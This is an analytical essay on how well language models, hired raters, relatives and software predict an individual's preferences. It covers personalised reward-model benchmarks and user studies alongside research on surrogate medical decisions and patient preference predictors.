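Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran an early test. They gave a language model somebody's profile, a question and two answers, and asked which answer that person preferred. The profiles listed demographic details and, in some datasets, personality traits or other information. In three datasets the correct answer came from the person in the profile. GPT-4, which had the highest average accuracy of the four models tested, did as follows:

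| Dataset | What the person did | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Scored answers from AI systems | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Answered questions in a US opinion survey | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | Responded to an upsetting news article | 59.1% |

Empathetic Conversation may have been hard because the articles were so negative that different people reacted to them in similar ways. GPT-4 scored 94.6 per cent on a fourth dataset, made from Reddit posts, but the correct answers in that dataset clearly reflect the profiles. A model needs little insight into a person to match a profile that mentions outdoor activities with the answer "I love hiking".

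GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM also depends less on knowing the person than it appears to. When Dong and colleagues reduced each profile to the person's religion, GPT-4 still got about 72.7 per cent of pairs right. They explain that one answer is clearly better in many PRISM pairs. GPT-4 could pick that answer without knowing anything about the person, and the person had usually picked it too. Survey questions have no better answer in that sense, but on OpinionQA the same reduction lowered accuracy only from about 63 to 59 per cent.

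To see whether people would do better, the researchers hired annotators to predict 300 of the OpinionQA answers from the same profiles, with three annotators per question. The annotators' majority vote was right 63.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error of more than five points. A developer who now pays strangers to guess individuals' opinions from profiles could probably switch to a model without losing accuracy. But both would be wrong more than a third of the time, and their similar accuracy is a reason to suspect that the profiles, as well as the model, are at fault.

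### Missing information and abstention

A profile can be accurate but irrelevant to the choice. Dong and colleagues call this problem *persona sparsity* and give the example that you can infer little about what somebody likes to drink from knowing she is a doctor. The woman planning her trip to Rome might have a profile with her age, job, education and nationality, but you couldn't infer from these that her mother tires easily. Adding facts helps only if they include the one that matters, and nobody can list in advance which facts will matter for every request.

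One response is to let the model abstain. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings of 80 or more as confident. GPT-4's confident predictions were much more accurate, but there were few of them:

| Dataset | Share of predictions that were confident | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
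| Empathetic Conversation | 1% (four cases) | 100% | 59% |

GPT-4's confident predictions were also right more often than those of the hired annotators (79.2 per cent compared with 71.4 per cent). The difference could be luck, because it is based on 48 predictions from GPT-4 and 42 from the annotators, not necessarily about the same questions.

Certainty ratings are useful only if they track the model's accuracy. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was confident about nearly all the OpinionQA questions and right about 57 per cent of them. Command R+, from Cohere, was confident about two out of roughly 3,000. A developer would have to set a separate certainty threshold for each model, using first-party labels. Offering the models a "tie" option worked worse than asking for certainty, because they rarely chose it.

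Even with GPT-4, letting the model abstain when it is unsure leaves 84 to 99 per cent of cases unlabelled, and the labelled cases are unrepresentative. On PRISM, when GPT-4 knew only the person's religion, it was confident about 92 pairs and right on 88 per cent of them. In such pairs, one answer is probably plainly better. A reward model trained only on them would learn what makes an answer good in general, but very little about how people differ in how they value speed and thoroughness.

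Throwing away the uncertain predictions also wastes information. When the options are close and errors are random, a label that is right with probability p carries as much information as (2p − 1)² labels from the person concerned. GPT-4's 480 confident predictions on OpinionQA are therefore worth about 175 labels from the people themselves, and its 2,535 uncertain ones are worth about 105. A developer could keep the uncertain predictions and give them less weight, but this would backfire if the model relies on stereotypes when its confidence is low, because its errors would then have a pattern. It would be safer to use the model's abstentions to decide when to ask the user.

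### A benchmark for personal preferences

Models newer than GPT-4 still have trouble with personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and judge models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question came with criteria based on what that user had said they needed. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that avoided them. A reward model or judge was correct if it preferred the first.

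Across the three subjects, Gemini-3-Flash did best, scoring 72 to 76 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65 to 71 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67 to 74 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Stronger models have come out since.

The users never saw either answer, so they did not choose the correct one. Hired annotators checked the answers against the criteria, and gave those meant to satisfy the user about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. Checking against the criteria is better than asking annotators which answer they like, because the criteria are based on the user's own words. But a user might still prefer an answer that misses some of her criteria, for instance because it is shorter.

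The main test also gave models no information about the user except the question. The 76 per cent therefore measures how often a generally good answer is also the one that fits the user. Ma and colleagues think models beat guessing because personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, one user with a problem at work had "communication with supervisor" as a criterion, and the answer that met it recommended talking to the supervisor, which most people would consider sensible. The answers that met the criteria also scored somewhat higher for general helpfulness.

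When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent. A current model can evidently apply a person's criteria easily, so the difficult part is finding out what they are. The figure is a generous upper limit, because each pair consisted of one answer written to satisfy the criteria and one written to miss them. Two ordinary answers would each satisfy some of the criteria, and a judge would then need to know how the user weighs them against each other.

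Adding the user's past questions directly to the input generally lowered the reward models' accuracy, since they had not been trained on such material. Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria, which they then gave to the reward model. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the version with no history. They also trained five kinds of reward model themselves, with and without information from the user's history. The information helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with a larger base model, but with a smaller one it lowered the best method's accuracy by one to three points on every subject.

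A reward model's accuracy on pairs also poorly predicted how well it trained an assistant. Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning. A judge model then scored the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and these scores was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Correlations that low across six models are weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor, though it did do better than two earlier benchmarks.

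A more accurate reward model can give worse results in training, as two of the six show. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate, ranking between 49 and 59 per cent of pairs correctly, yet it produced the second-best results in both tests. InternLM2-20B ranked 63 to 67 per cent correctly, but training against it cut the assistant's score on arts questions from 0.12 to below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did similar damage on questions about society. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, which may have made the damage worse.

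### Rankings by individual users

Chatbot Arena users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. These votes are first-party labels, whereas the users in *Personalized RewardBench* were not asked to choose. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked about 20 models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times.

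The researchers compared each user's ranking of the models with the ranking based on everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, and 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. If the second figure is right, the overall ranking would be almost useless for predicting which models a typical user likes.

That conclusion is too strong. The average user had submitted 59 different prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of that user's comparisons. Two people with identical tastes would get noticeably different rankings from so few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley-Terry model gives the lower figure because it is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may just be more sensitive to noise. A language model that wins its only comparison can top a Bradley-Terry ranking, whereas an Elo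 rating moves by at most 32 points per vote. The researchers' confidence intervals describe the average over users, not how much one user's ranking would change with another 59 votes. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would better show how much of the disagreement is real.

Some of the variation in users' rankings of language models can probably be predicted from their prompts. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a model on the topics and writing style of 97 users' prompts, then predicted how 18 other users would rate 20 language models. The error was 35 per cent lower for Elo ratings and 12 per cent lower for Bradley-Terry ratings than when every user was assigned the average ratings. The gains may be smaller for new users, since the researchers also used those 18 people to choose the model's design.

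### Researchers judging answers made for them

The MyScholarQA study is a more direct test because people judged outputs that a system had made for them, and judge models then tried to predict their verdicts. MyScholarQA, a research tool connected with the Allen Institute for AI, infers a profile of a researcher's interests, knowledge and style from papers she picks. When she asks a question, it proposes actions to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on a certain topic. It then writes a report with citations, following the actions she approves.

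Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, first evaluated the tool offline, as is usual in the field. They simulated users from real authors' published papers and had a judge model score the tool's output on 16 measures, on which it did well. Judge models given the simulated user's papers preferred the personalised actions to generic ones more than 90 per cent of the time. But in a pilot study, five real researchers had liked the two kinds about equally often.

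The main study involved 21 computer scientists. Each brought five papers and three questions, used the tool for 90 minutes and said what was wrong with its output. They made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied with 73 per cent of the profile statements, proposed actions and parts of reports. Balepur and colleagues then sorted the complaints and found nine common faults, none of which their offline measures had detected. Among complaints about actions, 43.8 per cent were that the action would narrow the report too much. Among complaints about reports, 38 per cent were that the content was too vague to be informative. The profiles also tended to generalise from one paper to all of the researcher's work.

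Some rarer complaints would be hard for any outsider to predict. Researchers rejected a few proposed actions because they did not trust the tool to carry them out, and they objected to some profile statements that were accurate but unimportant to them. An overseer who knows a user's field thoroughly might still not know how much the user trusts new software.

The offline measures might have failed only because the researchers had measured the wrong things. To check, they matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. They then gave four judge models a definition of the fault to look for, six examples, and the papers and other context that the person had seen, and asked them to predict whether the person had liked each output. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which would have been right about two thirds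 of the time.

This result rules out accurate judges, but not weak ones. Suppose a judge model flags half the disliked outputs and wrongly flags a quarter of the liked ones. It is right two thirds of the time, no better than the baseline. Yet when it compares a liked output with a disliked one, it favours the liked one 37.5 per cent of the time and the disliked one 12.5 per cent, and ties the other half. Averaged over many comparisons, its verdicts could still rank two versions of the tool, just as strangers' predictions of film ratings could rank recommender systems.

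Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or judge model might do better. Changing the number of examples made little difference, but they think that reward models trained on more data might succeed. The Bing study gives some support to this caveat about prompts, since the wording of a prompt greatly affected how well GPT-4 matched human labels. This sensitivity to wording also makes the problem worse for developers who don't check their model's predictions with users. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-technology conference in 2025, and only two included studies with the people who would use the system.

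### Reward models trained on ratings of personalised answers

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalised answers. These models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. The best general-purpose judge model reached about 0.37, and all the judge models rated personalised answers higher than people did.

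Those ratings came from three people hired through the recruitment site Prolific. The researchers had extracted facts about users from a public collection of real conversations, then combined those facts with prompts from a different dataset. The users had not written the prompts and never saw the answers, so the raters were judging what would suit someone else, and their judgments could not be checked against the users' own ratings.

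The raters' correlation with one another was 0.325, which limits how well any model could have matched them but doesn't fully explain the reward models' poor results. A fourth rater who agreed with the others equally well would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three. If the 0.3 figure refers to that average, the reward models did worse than another stranger would have. Zhang and colleagues say that the person being served should ideally do the judging, and suggest that future reward models may need to adapt to each user.

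The same study found errors before there was any answer to judge. The raters rejected or doubted many of the facts that a language model had extracted from the conversations. Over half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralisations, such as inferring that a user is learning French because she once asked for a translation. In another case, the model attributed five years' marketing experience to the user because of a fictional cover letter. A profile built this way can be worse than none, because a judge model has no reason to suspect that the profile is wrong.

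Models also disagreed with people about which facts should affect an answer. Each rater judged about 20 per cent of the facts to be relevant to a given prompt, while the five language models chose between 40 and 60 per cent. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did (an average kappa of 0.60 against 0.43), but agreement between models and raters was only 0.30. The models seem to share an error, so polling several of them would mostly repeat it. However, the raters were third parties, and some users might welcome more personal answers than the raters thought appropriate.

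More personalisation did not reliably make answers better. Even when the models used only facts that most raters considered relevant, the raters judged 54.6 per cent of personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, but the raters were indifferent to such mentions. Models that included more of these mentions in their own answers also tended to score them more highly, though this pattern is based on only five models. An assistant trained on those scores would probably learn to mention facts about its users explicitly.

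Training on human labels did improve the earlier stages. A small model trained on the raters' judgements picked relevant facts more accurately than any of the models without this training, including much larger ones. Another small model flagged doubtful facts for the language model to revise. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that raters accepted from 58 to more than 90 per cent. Judging whether a conversation supports a fact seems much easier to learn than predicting whether a reader will like an answer.

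### Information that improves prediction

A person's past choices are the most obvious addition to a profile, because they show what she chose in similar situations. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses these choices. The model reads several of the user's earlier prompts with the answers she preferred and rejected, along with any criteria she has stated. It then writes a description of what she is likely to want in the current situation, turns this into a weighted list of criteria, and uses the list to score each new answer. The criteria can therefore change with the situation, for instance if she wants short answers while driving and fuller ones at home.

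P-GenRM then repeats the process several times and averages the scores. To help with new users, who have made few choices, it adds scores based on the preferences of similar people, much as MovieLens did for films. The developers report an average improvement of 2.31 per cent over earlier personalised reward models on standard benchmarks, and about 3 per cent more from the averaging. In their preliminary tests, a description inferred from past choices improved accuracy, and stated criteria improved it further.

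P-GenRM's training signal combines users' recorded choices with a model's assessments. The correct answer in each pair is the one recorded as the user's choice, but the training also rewards reasoning that a judge model rates as covering the user's criteria, some of which are synthetic. The reported gains are small compared with the gap between 76 per cent and the 98 per cent or more that Gemini-3-Flash reached on the other benchmark when it was given the true criteria.

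Users' behaviour while reading also provides information about their preferences, without any effort from them. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to ask language models about topics of their choice. In one version of the task, a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Software recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The labels are first-party, although the workers were paid to ask the questions.

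Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55 per cent of the time, whatever their size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53 per cent of the time without any training on the task. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64 per cent on the 695 pairs. That figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues used all the data, including the pairs they later tested on, to pick the 50 most informative measurements. With every measurement included, accuracy was 60.7 per cent, still an improvement of more than five points.

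People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, particularly for long answers, which workers had to scroll through. This makes the method practical for a website, since a developer can record mouse movements without a camera. Chang and colleagues warn, however, that companies might record them without consent.

These signals exist only after a user has seen an answer, so a developer cannot use them to predict how that user would react to a new one, but they can supply cheap labels for training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on preferences predicted from mouse data, and the average quality score rose by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from text raised it by 0.12, and training on the workers' own stated preferences raised it by 0.11. These results may not mean that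 predicted preferences are a better reward signal than stated ones, which would be surprising, because the training methods also differed: only the predictions came with a measure of confidence. GPT-4.1-mini gave the quality scores, and the workers did not say which of the resulting models they preferred.

There is less evidence about edits. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that improved language models by using people's edits, replies and clicks, but a better model is only indirect evidence of better prediction. Edits can also be ambiguous. Researchers using MyScholarQA could change its profile of them and its proposed actions, and one avoided complex actions until the tool showed that it understood the basics. A system that learned from those edits might conclude that the researcher preferred simple reports.

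Asking the user could in principle supply the fact that a profile lacks. The jump to 98 per cent or more with true criteria suggests that a good answer might be valuable, but the experiment supplied those criteria without anyone having to ask or answer a question. Answering questions also takes time. Researchers whom Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked the follow-up questions in existing research tools because they had to explain their needs again for every request. Many of those who tried MyScholarQA preferred to correct a lasting profile once and then choose from a list of proposed actions.

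## Relatives and strangers choosing for another person

A patient in a coma cannot say what treatment she wants, so someone else, usually a relative, has to decide for her. Many studies have tested how well relatives predict what patients would choose. Most of the questions involve the same value tradeoff, between length and quality of life, and this is probably the best-studied case of people predicting how someone else would make a tradeoff.

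### Substituted judgement

A *surrogate* makes medical decisions for somebody else. In many countries, surrogates have to follow *substituted judgement*, which means choosing as the patient would if she could, rather than choosing what they would want for themselves or what they think best. A son whose comatose mother needs dialysis, for example, should try to work out whether she would want it. The main alternative is the *best interests* standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

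*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same decision. In AI training, the patient corresponds to the user and the surrogate to an overseer, who answers the factual question by predicting the user's preference.

The answer often depends on how the patient weighs one outcome against another. Suppose a treatment will keep her alive, with a chance q that she recovers and a chance 1 − q that she stays unconscious for good. Give death a value of 0, recovery a value of V and permanent unconsciousness a value of −L. She should accept the treatment if

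qV > (1 − q)L

If she dreads permanent unconsciousness as much as she values recovery, she should accept only when the chance of recovery is above 50 per cent. If she values recovery 99 times as much as she dreads unconsciousness, she should accept any chance above 1 per cent. Her son may know that she loves life and is afraid of lingering, but not know which threshold applies to her.

### How well relatives predict

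*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want various treatments in hypothetical situations, such as being revived if their heart stopped after months in a coma. Surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of responses, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

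Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

Later reviewers have also found poor agreement between patients and surrogates, though they warn that the studies vary in quality and may not generalise. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussing end-of-life care makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, but not necessarily more accurate. If so, these conversations may mainly make surrogates more confident.

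Whether 68 per cent is good depends on how accurately someone could predict without knowing the patient. The same three researchers tested this in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), using a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it gives at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. This assigns everyone roughly the 99-to-1 tradeoff. Where a situation gave no numbers, the researchers went by whether it described the outlook positively or negatively.

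The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are above 68 per cent because the comparison left out many of the harder situations. On these questions, knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no overall advantage over knowing what most Americans want.

Surrogates and the rule could have been wrong about different patients, so surrogates may still have known things that the rule did not capture. If their errors were unrelated, the two would agree in about two thirds of cases and be right in 93 per cent of those. Their errors probably overlap, since both will tend to be wrong about patients with unusual wishes, but disagreement between two such predictions could still be a useful sign that more evidence is needed.

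All these figures come from hypothetical questions. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

### Patients who change their minds

Some of the surrogates' apparent errors may occur because patients change their own answers. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that reported how often preferences stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, and seriously ill patients were more consistent than healthier older people.

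Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a review of 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But they counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, and some studies asked up to seven times. If each patient had a 15 per cent chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next, two interviews would record a change in 15 per cent of patients, and seven would record one in 62 per cent. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

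The two reviews therefore differ less than they seem to, though they also covered different questions. Murali and colleagues included patients' broad goals and where they wanted to die, while Auriemma's team excluded studies only about the place of care.

Random slips in patients' answers make surrogates look less accurate than they are. If patients with fixed preferences repeat 80 per cent of their answers, surrogates who match 68 per cent of the answers correctly predict 73 per cent of the underlying preferences. If patients repeat only 70 per cent of their answers, that figure rises to 78 per cent. These adjustments are probably too generous, because they treat every changed answer as a slip. Some changes over weeks or months are real changes of mind, and surrogates only had to predict the answers patients gave in the study.

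Patients' wishes can also really change. Hopelessness, depression, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the prognosis were each associated with changes in at least one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. A patient who writes down her wishes while healthy is also predicting what she will want when she is ill. Murali and colleagues therefore recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded long before.

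### Projection by relatives and strangers

Surrogates often seem to predict that a patient wants what they would want themselves. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) studied 60 students predicting a parent's wishes and 361 elderly patients with their chosen surrogates. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than the patients' wishes, and most of their mistakes came from wrongly assuming that the patient shared their view.

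In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions and predict their partner's. Here too, participants expected their partner to decide much as they would.

Predictions that resemble a surrogate's own wishes do not by themselves prove projection, since couples may really be alike. Surrogates might also draw on what they know about people from the same family, religion or generation. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. To test whether relatives might be better at predicting a person's broader outlook than individual treatment decisions, they had 90 pairs of family members rank 47 statements about the end of life. As the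 title indicates, relatives did not predict this outlook well either.

People can also impose their own ideals on strangers. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let some participants decide which options others would have when choosing between less money sooner and more money later. These participants often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they thought this helped the people choosing.

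Participants removed the impatient options even when every payment was in the future, so not all of these restrictions can be defended as protecting people from being tempted by immediate money into choices they later regret. Participants seemed to be steering other people towards the choices they aspired to make themselves, which the researchers call *ideals-projective paternalism*. They did not mainly remove options that they themselves struggled to resist.

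Someone who removes an option may know that the other person would take it, whereas a surrogate may be mistaken about what a patient wants. Similarly, a rater who thinks users ought to read thorough answers could predict that a user wants a short answer and still mark it down, and teaching the rater to predict better would not solve that problem.

### When projection helps

Projection is a reasonable strategy for someone who knows little else. In *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that your own preference is evidence about other people's, because you are one of them. Suppose you have no idea what share of people would want a treatment, so that every share from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. If you then notice that you would want it yourself, you have a sample of one. Bayes' rule gives an expected share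 of

∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. You should therefore think there is a two-in-three chance that the next person wants it too. Assuming that nobody else's preferences resemble yours would throw this evidence away.

Stephen Hoch found in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987) that many people would have predicted others' attitudes more accurately if they had projected their own more. The results from Fagerlin and colleagues also support this defence of projection. Although projection caused most of the surrogates' errors, they were right more often when they predicted that the patient shared their preference than when they predicted a difference.

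A person's own preference is a less reliable guide to what a stranger would want than a survey is. One US survey found that 75 per cent of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If each person assumed that a randomly chosen stranger agreed with them, they would be right in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent, of cases. Someone who knew the survey result could predict refusal every time and be right in 75 per cent. A relative who assumes that the patient shares her preference is right as often as the two would choose alike, which is more than 62.5 per cent of the time if she resembles the patient more than a stranger does. She should depart from her own preference only when she has good evidence that the patient's differs.

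This also explains why halfway predictions did little harm in the level-of-detail example when raters' average taste matched users' average taste. A developer can do better by surveying many of the assistant's users than by relying on one rater's taste.

### Imagining another person's view and asking for it

One possible remedy for projection is to tell people to imagine the other person's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this in 25 experiments, in which participants judged emotions from faces, tried to spot lies or predicted their spouse's preferences, among other tasks. Most people expected that taking the other person's perspective would make them more accurate.

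Accuracy did not consistently improve, and overall it fell slightly if it changed at all. Participants relied less on their own views, but whatever they relied on instead was no more accurate. In some experiments they also became more confident. In the final experiment, however, talking to the other person made predictions more accurate.

That seems to conflict with the finding that earlier discussions didn't help medical surrogates. One likely explanation is that those discussions didn't cover the right questions. A mother may tell her son that she never wants to be "kept alive by machines", but he still wouldn't know whether she would accept a ventilator for a week to recover from pneumonia. Her wishes may also have changed since they talked. Asking is most useful when the question closely matches the actual decision and comes shortly before it.

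These experiments cast doubt on the common practice of asking raters to imagine receiving the answer themselves. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters this instruction for borderline cases, but it gave them no new information about the customer. A sentence from the customer about what the answer was for might have helped more.

### Predicting what patients want with software

The 2007 rule was an early version of a *patient preference predictor*, a program that uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the full proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A large survey would ask people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record details such as their age, education and religion. The program would then look for patterns. If 90 per cent of people similar to a patient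 would refuse antibiotics in her situation, doctors would have strong evidence that she would too.

Shalowitz and colleagues had suggested three ways to use such predictions. A doctor could show the prediction to the surrogate, who would still decide. The prediction could replace the surrogate. Or people could say in advance which of the two they would prefer.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) reports the first test of a predictor built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor's average accuracy was at most 70.6 per cent, which the paper describes as similar to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. But those estimates came from other studies with different questions, so the comparison is indirect. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most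 common answer would have been right.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on material from the individual patient. This could include health records, past treatment decisions, questionnaire answers, emails and, if the patient allows it, social media posts. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she felt about each.

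Nobody had built such a system when they wrote, and they argued by analogy from models that predicted film ratings and survey answers. They also set a low bar by describing surrogates' accuracy as seeming to "hover around chance". This understates surrogates' accuracy, which was 68 per cent in the 2006 review. The simple population rule is a more demanding comparison, because a personalised predictor that cannot beat it gains no accuracy from reading a patient's emails.

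*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, cites a study in which language models given interviews with people predicted their attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy. The figure appears to come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), where it means that the models matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the models would be right about 68 per cent of the time.

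*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma for the personalised version. If a patient's records contain evidence about what she would want, doctors and relatives can read it directly, with its context. Without such evidence, the model can only produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. The dilemma is strongest when a single document makes her wishes clear. A model might still be useful if the evidence were spread thinly across thousands of messages, since no relative could read and weigh them all. But language models that extract facts from conversations tend to overgeneralise, so relatives would need to see the evidence as well as the model's conclusion.

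Earp and colleagues suggest something similar. In an example they quote, the model supports its prediction with an email a man wrote after his friend's father had a stroke, saying that he himself would never want to be kept alive in such a state. His relatives could then judge how much weight to give that remark.

Checking these predictions on real patients is very hard. Patients who die cannot confirm what they would have wanted, and the illness may have changed those who recover. Researchers can instead test predictors by asking hypothetical questions of healthy people, or of patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues accept that neither test can establish what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and argue for judging predictors and surrogates by the same standards. A predictor that was only as accurate as surrogates could still help patients who have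 no relatives to speak for them.

### The autonomy objection

Some philosophers doubt that greater accuracy would make a predictor an acceptable way to decide. Their objection, in its general form, runs as follows:

1. Respecting a person's autonomy means respecting her decisions, which she makes for her own reasons.
2. A prediction of what she would decide is not a decision of hers, even if it is correct.
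3. Acting on an accurate prediction therefore gives her the treatment she would have chosen without carrying out any choice she made.
4. To respect her former autonomy, the method of deciding needs some further connection to her, such as a basis in her own reasons or her consent to the method.
5. A statistical predictor has no such connection.

So accuracy alone does not show that a predictor respects her autonomy, even if it beats her family at predicting what she wants.

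The second premise is hard to deny, since a friend who correctly guesses how you will vote has not cast your vote. But a relative who correctly guesses what a patient would choose has not made the patient's choice either. The objection therefore counts against predictors in particular only if relatives have a connection to the patient that predictors lack.

Philosophers disagree about what that connection is. Stephen John's strong version of the objection, as the 2024 proposal describes it, allows only reasons, values and evidence that the patient considered or would have considered. A woman deciding about a ventilator would probably not consider what share of women her age refuse one. The personalised predictor partly answers this objection because it uses her own words and past decisions, but only if the prediction really depends on those words. Starke and Jox worry that a language model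 might fall back on the most common view in its original training data and present a statistic about other people as the patient's own opinion.

Other critics say that a machine cannot understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates don't always understand them either. If a grandfather has said that he would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. This reply is good when the patient has stated a wish, but less convincing when the predictor has to infer one, because a relative might need to understand the patient's reasons to see that a new situation is different.

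Mainz (2023) objects that patients may care how others work out their preferences, as well as which treatment they get. Someone might not want a program to read her messages, even if it would predict her wishes correctly. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to allow a predictor and what information it may use. If a patient agrees, using the predictor carries out her decision about the method, which answers the objection in her case. The objection still applies to patients who never considered the question, and many people do not even complete an advance directive.

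In work by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), cited in Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients prefer. Patients also tend to rank accurate treatment decisions above sparing their families stress. Surrogates are less willing to let the patient's preferences determine how the decision is made.

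These findings weaken the assumption that patients want their families to decide however much accuracy is lost. But they cannot show what a particular patient wanted if she never said. Inferring from the majority's view that she would have accepted a predictor is another prediction from population data, this time about the method instead of the treatment. The findings support a default that people can opt out of in advance better than they support overriding a family whose mother might have been among the 21.8 per cent.

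A family may also have a claim to decide that doesn't depend on how accurately it predicts the patient's wishes. In Coyne's terms, a patient who asks her daughter to decide gives the daughter authority, and the daughter's decision would still count even if a program predicted better. Shalowitz and colleagues distinguish patients who care most about which decision is made from those who care most about who makes it.

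### When the user can still be asked

The evidence about prediction applies fairly directly to AI systems. Relatives who had known a patient for years predicted the patient's choices no more accurately than a rule about Americans in general, so a long user history does not guarantee that an assistant can predict its user's tradeoffs. Developers should compare the accuracy of personalised predictions with that of predicting the typical user's choice for everyone. They also have reason to expect raters to project their own preferences onto users, and little reason to expect that telling raters to imagine the user will prevent this.

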